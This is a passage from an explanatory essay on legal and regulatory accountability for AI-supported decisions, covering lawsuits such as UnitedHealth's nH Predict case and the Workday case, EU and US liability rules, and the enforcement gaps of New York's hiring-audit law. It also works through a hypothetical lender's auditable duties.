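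- policies on care after hospital treatment, and documents analysing nH Predict, back to 2017, two years before the company says it began using the program
- documents about the program's goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- projected savings from buying naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs it
- performance reviews and pay criteria for the staff who recommend care
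- papers and members' names from the company's internal AI Review Board

The judge refused to order disclosure of the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the program. That makes sense for a contract claim that depends on whether doctors made the decisions. A claim that the program was inaccurate would need those materials instead. The order also shows why an oversight committee should write minutes it would be willing to defend in court.

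There is still no judgement, and some of the people who were denied care have already died. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, but in September the judge extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to others.

### What a claimant must prove

These cases follow different legal routes, and the facts in dispute depend on the route. The details vary by country, but the main elements are fairly stable.

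| Route | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty for the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care and broke it, and this caused a loss the law recognises | A lender generally has no duty to lend, and courts are wary of purely financial losses |
| Indirect discrimination | A particular practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage; the defendant may then try to justify it | She needs figures for thousands of applicants |
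| Agency | A company acted on another's behalf in doing the thing she complains of, as well as the wrong itself | Her lender kept the final decision |
| Strict product liability | The product was defective and caused damage of a kind the law covers; carelessness is irrelevant | Her loss is financial |

A claimant in negligence has to identify careless conduct, such as building the system badly, buying it without tests or ignoring a warning. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, a type of negligence that requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss.

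A claimant can prove discrimination without statistics when a system contains an openly discriminatory rule, because the rule itself is the evidence. Rana (2026), in *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, describes the American case against iTutorGroup, whose software allegedly used a simple rule to turn away women from the age of 55 and men from the age of 60. Over 200 people with the right qualifications allegedly lost their chance this way, and the company settled the case in 2023 for $365,000. With a learning model, the claimant usually has to show a difference in outcomes and trace it to the tool.

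Agency law can make an AI system's provider liable as well as its deployer. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it could be its customers' agent if those customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, as the plaintiffs plausibly alleged. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in June 2026 the court went further under California law. It held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so Workday's liability need not depend on the employers'.

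That reasoning might not apply to the provider in the loan applicant's case, which sold the lender a copy of a frozen model and has never handled her application. The lender's officers also make the final decisions, although this is a weaker defence because they follow the model's recommendation 97% of the time.

### New rules on defences, evidence and shared fault

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument would therefore fail in California, and a defendant there can't use the responsibility gap as a defence, whatever philosophers conclude about it. The law creates no new claim, and a defendant can still argue that it took proper care, that the system didn't cause the harm or that somebody else was at fault.

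The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the developer can be strictly liable for a defect. Because the developer has the evidence, the directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose necessary and proportionate evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case, with protection for trade secrets.

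The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant may rebut each presumption.

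Suppose hospital software recommends ten times the right dose of insulin and a patient is injured. She could ask for the software's logs and test results, and if the developer withheld them, it would have to prove that the software was sound. The loan applicant gets neither of these protections, because the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination.

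The proposed AI Liability Directive was supposed to help with claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had led to a system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive probably would not have covered the applicant's case anyway. Its preamble excluded cases where a person made the decision and the AI only gave information or advice, as happens in most AI-supported decisions.

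Colorado's SB 26-189 replaced the state's 2024 AI act and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The law provides for developers and deployers to share fault. If the provider trained the model on too few people with short employment histories, and the lender ignored a warning about this, neither could expect to put all the blame on the other.

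Only the state's attorney general can enforce the statute. This protects companies from a flood of private suits over, say, a letter sent on the 31st day, and a public enforcer can demand records that no single applicant could afford to pursue. But the applicant then depends on an office whose limited staff may have no interest in a lender with 10,000 applications a year. She could still sue under other laws, such as those on discrimination, and how fault is shared presumably matters most in those suits.

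### Punishment, payment and concealment

Making the organisation pay is practical because it has more money than its staff, and the claimant doesn't have to work out which employee was at fault. But the people who made the decisions may be unaffected. Taxpayers, including the victims, funded the Robodebt settlements.

In a sealed chapter of its report, Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended civil and criminal proceedings against several people (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). In 2024, a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of departments, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Those who had already left could no longer face most workplace penalties. In the Netherlands, prosecutors decided in 2021 not to open a criminal investigation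 into the tax authority.

Harsh punishment can also make it harder to learn about mistakes. For example, the lender's model owner notices in May that she misread the provider's test report. Suppose the lender would take $10,000 from her pay however it learned of the mistake, and there is a 20% chance that someone else would discover it. Keeping quiet would cost her $2,000 on average, and reporting it would cost $10,000. If the lender doubled the penalty to deter mistakes, the average amount she saves by keeping quiet would rise from $8,000 to $16,000.

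The lender could change this by cutting the penalty for self-reported mistakes to $1,000, which is less than the $2,000 that silence costs. Or it could add a penalty for concealment, which would have to exceed $40,000 to make reporting cheaper. People don't usually calculate like this, and some would report anyway. Still, in the 1990s the psychologist Amy Edmondson found that hospital wards where nurses felt safe discussing mistakes recorded more medication errors, apparently because staff in the other wards hid theirs. This is consistent with the calculation, but only suggestive, because she studied just eight wards.

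Organisations hide things for the same reason. After the Workday ruling, Maatman and colleagues advised companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. This is sensible legal advice, but if every company follows it, courts will have the hardest time seeing the most useful evidence about discrimination. A legislature could require companies to give basic test results to a regulator while letting them keep their lawyers' opinions about those results privileged.

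The argument supports leniency only towards honest mistakes. The Robodebt officials who misled the Ombudsman did more than make an error, and a mild response to them would teach others that misleading a forum is safe. It seems best to punish individuals only for recklessness, deception and ignoring warnings, and to have the organisation pay for other mistakes without waiting to find out who was to blame.

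Compensating the applicant is also only part of the repair. If the lender leaves the model as it is, it will refuse similar people next month. It should reopen the 400 refusals of people with short employment histories, starting with those who had the least margin for error, and tell the applicants what it found.

### Two routes for the applicant

The applicant could sue for negligence if the lender's letter had misled her. The letter said she would have scored 600 if her debt payments had been 30% of her income or less. Suppose an analyst had copied that threshold from an old version of the model, and the current version subtracts the 60 points from anyone above 25%. The applicant closes a fixed-term savings account early to pay off a credit card, and pays a $300 fee for doing so. Her debt payments fall from $1,050 to $880 a month, or 29% of her income, and the model again scores her at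 540.

She could bring much the same claim as Moffatt. The letter shows what the lender told her, and a rerun of the model shows that it was untrue. The lender was careless because nobody had checked the sentence against the version in use. Bank records show that she broke the savings account two days after the letter arrived, so she relied on the letter and lost $300. The lender might argue that it owed her no duty of care because she was still only an applicant, but it wrote to her about her own case and invited her to act on what it said. If she wins, she gets her $300, perhaps with interest and fees, but she doesn't get the loan, because her claim is about the letter and not the refusal.

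The applicant could challenge the refusal itself under discrimination law. Suppose she moved to her current branch when she returned from maternity leave, as is common among women who apply to the lender. Suppose also that she lives somewhere that bans indirect sex discrimination in lending, as Britain does. (Such claims may become unavailable in the United States, where the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to drop them from its lending rules.) The lender's records show that the model recommended refusing 34% of women (1,700 of 5,000) and 26% of men (1,300 of 5,000).

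Her expert reruns the model without the 60-point deduction. It now recommends refusing 1,350 women and 1,250 men, or 27% and 25%. The deduction accounts for six points of the original eight-point gap between women and men. Unlike Workday, the lender holds its own applicants' data, so it can't send her to someone else for it. If the lender has never recorded applicants' sex, the expert would have to estimate it from first names, which would make the result less certain.

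The lender can try to justify the deduction by showing that people new to their jobs repay less often. But the provider had warned that the model was unreliable for these people, and the lender could have achieved its purpose with less harm to women by asking about total time with an employer instead of time at one branch. The applicant can also show that the deduction affected her. Without it she would have scored 600, above the cut-off, and the officer noted "short time in job" as a reason.

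If she wins, the court could award her the extra $500 she paid for credit elsewhere and, in Britain, compensation for injured feelings. The lender would also have good reason to change the deduction, because other women could bring the same claim. But the case might take two years and cost far more than $500, so she would probably need backing from a charity, a public equality body or a group of other applicants. Within months, an ombudsman could have read the payslip and told the lender to reconsider her application.

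## How principles of accountability become enforceable duties

An ombudsman or a court can hold the lender only to duties it has. Suppose the lender's website says, "We are accountable for our AI-supported decisions." The applicant could quote this in her complaint, but it wouldn't help her much, because it doesn't commit anyone to a specific action by a specific date. Official texts on AI, including some laws, often use the word just as loosely.

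### Accountability in three official texts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the accountability principle, "AI actors" should be accountable for an AI system's proper functioning and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles and the context. AI actors are everyone who plays an active part in the system's life cycle. The 2024 revision added that they should keep data, processes and decisions traceable, so that somebody can analyse the outputs and respond to inquiries. The principle does not specify who may inquire or how soon an answer is due. It is also only a recommendation, which probably made it easier for dozens of governments to agree on it.

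Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, legally responsible for following six principles, such as fairness and accuracy. The controller must also "be able to demonstrate" that it follows them. Breaches can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the article doesn't specify what would demonstrate fairness. A lender, for example, might rely on a written policy or on a blind trial, and it might learn only in a dispute whether that was enough.

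The EU AI Act defines dozens of terms, but not "accountability". Its preamble lists seven ethical principles from a 2019 expert group and explains all of them except accountability. Among the binding articles, Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A provider could probably comply with a good organisation chart and some job descriptions, even if nobody on the chart had the power to withdraw the model. The Act also contains many concrete duties, such as keeping logs for six months, but it doesn't present them as what accountability means.

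### Seven questions for a duty

An outsider can tell whether somebody has broken a duty if the text specifies who must act, what triggers the duty, what they must do, by when, for whom, with what proof, and what follows a breach. If any of these is missing, an organisation can use the gap to avoid the duty. For example, without a deadline, a lender that must reply to an applicant can delay indefinitely without breaching the duty.

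Canada's federal government issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 for its own departments. The directive covers systems that help officials decide as well as systems that decide alone. Before a department starts using a system, the senior official in charge of the programme must complete and publish a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I for brief and easily reversed effects to Level IV for permanent ones.

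The duties increase with the level. At Levels I and II the system may decide without a human, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. In the 2019 version, Level I required only a general explanation on a website. At Level II, someone refused a benefit could ask for an explanation of her own case, and at Levels III and IV the explanation had to come with the refusal. A Level IV system also needed approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration.

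The table gives one point for a clear answer and half a point for a partial one.

| Question | OECD principle | GDPR Article 5(2) | AI Act's "accountability framework" | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Partly: all AI actors, by role | Yes: the controller | Yes: the provider of a high-risk system | Yes: the official in charge of the programme |
| What triggers it? | No | Yes: any use of personal data | Yes: putting the system on the market | Yes: a system that makes or assists a decision |
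| What must they do? | Partly: keep things traceable | Partly: follow six broad principles and be able to show it | Partly: write down who is responsible for what | Yes: the assessment and that level's duties |
| By when? | No | Partly: throughout the use of the data | Yes: before the sale | Yes: before use |
| For whom? | No | Partly: in practice, the regulator | Partly: regulators may ask to see it | Yes: the people affected and the public |
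| With what proof? | Partly: records of some kind | Partly: whatever demonstrates compliance | Yes: documents kept for ten years | Yes: the published assessment |
| What follows a breach? | No | Yes: a fine | Yes: a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Partly: whatever the Treasury Board thinks fit |
| Score out of 7 | 1.5 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 |

A high score means a breach would be easy to detect, but the duty may still be weak. The AI Act's framework scores 6, although it might require little more than an organisation chart. Canada's directive requires much more, but departments fill in the questionnaire on their own systems. A department that rates its system at Level II avoids the Level III duties, though publication at least lets outsiders dispute the rating.

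### New York's hiring law

New York City set enforceable duties for employers that use hiring software in *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools*. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and must answer written requests about the data within 30 days. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

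The city's rules require the auditor to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get an "impact ratio". In the city's example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

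Enforcement began in July 2023. That autumn, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

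These numbers suggest widespread noncompliance but don't prove it, because an employer without a report might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might use one but have decided that the law doesn't cover it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify any that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

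Many of the 23 may have been right, because the city defined coverage narrowly. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and gives experience and a writing test 30% each. If the employer changes the weights to 32%, 34% and 34%, the law no longer applies, although the tool is the same and most candidates would get the same result.

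This definition is precise, but whether it applies depends on something only the employer knows. The same is true of Colorado's influence test, except that Colorado presumes influence and requires the company to disprove it. An outsider must therefore also be able to check the answer to any of the seven questions. Wright and colleagues recommend basing coverage on the system's purpose, so that any tool that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking would be covered, however the employer claims to use it.

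### An enforcer without the means

The city assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which relied on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then the department's commissioner, told a council committee that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work when the law passed. She added that it had not received many complaints.

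The State Comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, found some reasons for that in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. A candidate who never received a notice would also have had little reason to call.

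The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. The department could have used its own enforcement workbook and consulted the city's technology office, but did neither. In all 32 cases the documents were public and the requirements were specific, so the law's wording can't explain the difference in findings. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and asking companies to demonstrate their tools.

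Enforcement may now become stricter without any change to the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and it lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

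### What the published audits leave out

The reports that employers did publish were largely favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fail this rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

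Employers have a reason to keep the report private. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and fully comply, but doing so gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Keeping the report private risks at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and only if somebody notices, while a discrimination case could cost far more. A legislature could change this incentive by setting a minimum ratio or by giving some protection to companies that publish and then fix the problem.

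A favourable ratio may also be misleading. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Many lacked demographic data for some applicants, and the researchers showed that tools that appeared to pass the four-fifths rule could often fail it once those applicants were taken into account.

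The city's own example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If only 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 412, or 41%, and their ratio would drop from 0.84 to just under 0.8.

Combining data across jobs or employers can also hide disparities. The rules let several employers share one audit, and the city's example uses data that a software supplier collected from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that this blurs the differences between jobs and between employers. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, a ratio of 0.6, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for office jobs. In the combined data, it selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the published ratio is 1.0 even though the tool fails the four-fifths rule for both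 kinds of job.

The city also left much to the auditor's discretion, including, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore test the same tool and reach different results. Employers also often replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues had to save their own copies to compare years.

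### Delay in Europe

Governments can also weaken a duty before anyone has to comply with it. When the EU passed the AI Act in 2024, most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved that date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

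Missing technical standards were one of the reasons. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the standards are supposed to turn such words into something an engineer can test. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers have kept up to date, records that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and that the bodies missed both that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on how providers manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

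It is reasonable not to fine a provider for missing a standard that nobody has defined, but that argument doesn't cover everything the EU postponed. The lender hardly needs a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses a scoring model, yet that duty also moved to December 2027.

### Replacement in Colorado

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in May 2024. According to LawFuel, companies that used high-risk systems would have had to run risk management programmes, assess each system's effects every year, inform consumers, and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Industry objected strongly, and the governor also had reservations. The legislature moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

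On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block Colorado's 2024 act, and the US Department of Justice intervened in the case. On 14 May Colorado replaced the act with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law dropped the general duty of reasonable care and the annual assessments. It kept duties towards individuals, such as the letter within 30 days and the human review.

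The replacement made the law more precise but narrower. It is easier to check whether a letter arrived within 30 days than whether a company took reasonable care. But a lender that knew its model underrated people with short employment histories might have broken the 2024 act by doing nothing, while under the new act it could comply by sending each of them a prompt and accurate letter. Discrimination law would still apply, but only if the pattern harmed a protected group.

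Colorado's detailed rules are not yet final and enforcement is on hold because of xAI's case, so the law could take effect on 1 January with nobody able to enforce it. More than two and a half years after the first act, no company in the state has had to comply with either version.

### Whether precise duties are worth their cost

Critics of detailed rules object first to their cost. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the recent changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Compliance can also cost small lenders more per application. Suppose the lender spends ten minutes on each of its 2,910 refusal letters and an hour on each of 291 reviews, or 776 hours in all. At $50 an hour this costs $38,800, and an independent test of the model adds $40,000. For 10,000 applications, the total is about $8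 per application. A lender with 500 applications and the same refusal rate would pay about $84 per application, because the test costs the same regardless of the number of applications.

Small companies could share one test, as New York allows, but a shared test relies on combined data, which can hide a problem. Canada's approach, which sets stricter duties for decisions with greater impact, helps more, although a small lender's refusal can hurt an applicant as much as a large lender's.

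A second complaint is that precise duties reward paperwork. In New York, an employer can comply with the law while using a discriminatory tool if its audit is recent, but breaks the law by using a fair tool if the audit is 13 months old. Candidates may ask for an alternative to the tool, but the employer usually doesn't have to provide one, according to Wright and colleagues. Staff who spend time on duties like these have less time to find out whether good candidates are being rejected.

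The case against vague duties is that nobody can tell when an organisation has broken one. To enforce a commitment such as "we are accountable", a regulator would have to persuade a court of what the phrase requires, and an agency with few staff will usually pick an easier case. Vague duties also leave careful companies unsure whether they have done enough.

A vague duty can still be enforced. In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined a PwC company €150,000, partly under Article 5(2) of the GDPR. The company had told employees that it processed their data with their consent when it was relying on other grounds, and it couldn't show the regulator how it had chosen a legal basis. The EU's Court of Justice has since confirmed that the burden of proof under Article 5(2) is on the controller. A broad principle can have an effect when it is backed by that burden of proof, large fines and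 a specialist regulator, none of which the OECD principle has.

New York's experience is weaker evidence against precise duties than it first appears. Most of the problems came from letting employers decide whether the law covered them, setting no minimum result, and giving the work to an understaffed agency. A vaguer law would have had the same problems and left the Comptroller with nothing to count. The best arrangement is probably a set of precise duties for things an outsider can check, plus one broad duty of fairness for harm those duties miss. The organisation would bear the burden of proof under the broad duty.

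### The lender's seven duties

The lender can keep its sentence as the broad promise and put specific duties under it. These duties should apply to every application the model scored, whether or not an officer says she relied on the score. Otherwise the lender could excuse itself in the same way as New York's employers.

| Duty | Owner | Deadline | Measure | If the lender misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
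| 1. Send each refused applicant the reasons, the model's part in the decision, the data used and a contact | Head of lending | 30 days after the refusal | All 50 letters in a random sample are on time and match the file | Corrected letters, and more time to ask for a review |
| 2. Record the model's output and what the officer saw, did and wrote | Model owner | When the officer decides | An outsider can reconstruct all 20 decisions in a sample | A new decision on any refusal without a full record |
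| 3. Have a different officer, who doesn't see the score, review any refusal on request | Head of lending | 20 working days after the request | Dates, evidence considered and results for every request | $50 to the applicant, and a decision from a senior underwriter within two days |
| 4. Make sure officers catch wrong recommendations | Head of lending | A test every six months | Officers catch 60 of 100 planted errors; 50 or fewer is a failure | Officers stop seeing recommendations until they pass |
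| 5. Test the model if the refusal rate for people with short employment histories rises by five percentage points | Model owner | Two weeks after the rise | A dated report with results by group | Automatic suspension of the model |
| 6. Answer the lender's technical questions | Provider, under the contract | Ten working days | A log of questions and answers | The lender withholds 10% of that quarter's fee |
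| 7. Publish the results for the other six duties, including failures | Board | 31 March each year | The figures match the auditor's | The auditor informs the regulator, and directors lose that year's bonus |

The lender owes applicants the letters and reviews, and the provider owes the lender its answers. Those responsible for the other duties answer to the board, which answers to the public and the regulator. Most of the consequences put something right for applicants or stop a faulty process. Only the directors lose pay, and the penalty is for failing to publish accurate results, so they can't protect their bonuses by hiding bad results.

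### How an auditor would find each duty unmet

The auditor should be independent roughly as New York defines it, meaning she had no part in building or using the model and has no financial interest in the lender or the provider. She only has to decide whether certain things happened, not whether the lender was "accountable".

To check the letters, she draws 50 names from the list of refusals, because the folder of letters would not show her an applicant who never got one. She compares each letter with the file and reruns the model. One letter gives the outdated 30% debt threshold, so the lender has not met the duty. If all 50 had been correct, she could have been fairly confident that no more than about 6% of all the letters were wrong.

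She tests the records by giving 20 of them to a colleague who has never worked in lending. In one case the colleague can't tell which version of the screen the officer saw. In another, the stored data produce a score of 552, but the record shows 540. Both refusals go back for a new decision.

The review log shows that the lender finished every recorded review within 20 working days. But the log can't show delays in requests that nobody recorded, so she searches the lender's incoming email for phrases such as "wrong" and "look again". She finds four requests that staff had filed as general complaints. She also checks the system's access records and finds that one reviewer opened the page with the score.

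The lender's internal audit team runs the test of officers, because the head of lending shouldn't assess her own department's work. Because of chance, officers who really catch 60% of errors will still catch 50 or fewer out of 100 about 3% of the time. Officers who really catch only 40%, as they do now, will catch more than 50 about 2% of the time. A result of 50 or fewer is good evidence of a problem, and a result from 51 to 59 calls for a second test. The auditor checks that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones and that nobody warned the officers.

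To check the fifth duty, she recalculates the monthly refusal rates from the raw data. The rate for people with short employment histories rose from 40% to 46% in May, but the model owner did not report until late July. The model should have gone out of use in mid-June, so the lender failed to meet the duty even if the report found nothing wrong with the model.

She needs only a few minutes to check whether the provider met its duty. The lender asked on 3 June how many people in the training data had been in their jobs for less than two years, and the provider answered three weeks later. If the lender paid the full fee anyway, she reports that as well, because the provider will soon stop worrying about a consequence that nobody applies.

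On 1 April she looks for the board's report on the lender's website. If it is there, she compares it with her own findings. A report that lists 291 reviews and leaves out the four misfiled requests is wrong, though she would treat an honest miscount differently from a deliberate omission.

So far these are only the lender's own rules, and it could drop them next year. It can make them harder to drop by writing the duties owed to applicants into the terms of the application form, or by giving a formal undertaking to its regulator. Even publishing the rules may have legal effects, since consumer law in many countries forbids misleading claims about a service. A published promise can also support a contract claim, as in the UnitedHealth case. The lender's lawyers may advise against publishing for this reason, but an applicant comparing lenders could reasonably prefer one that had published its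 rules.
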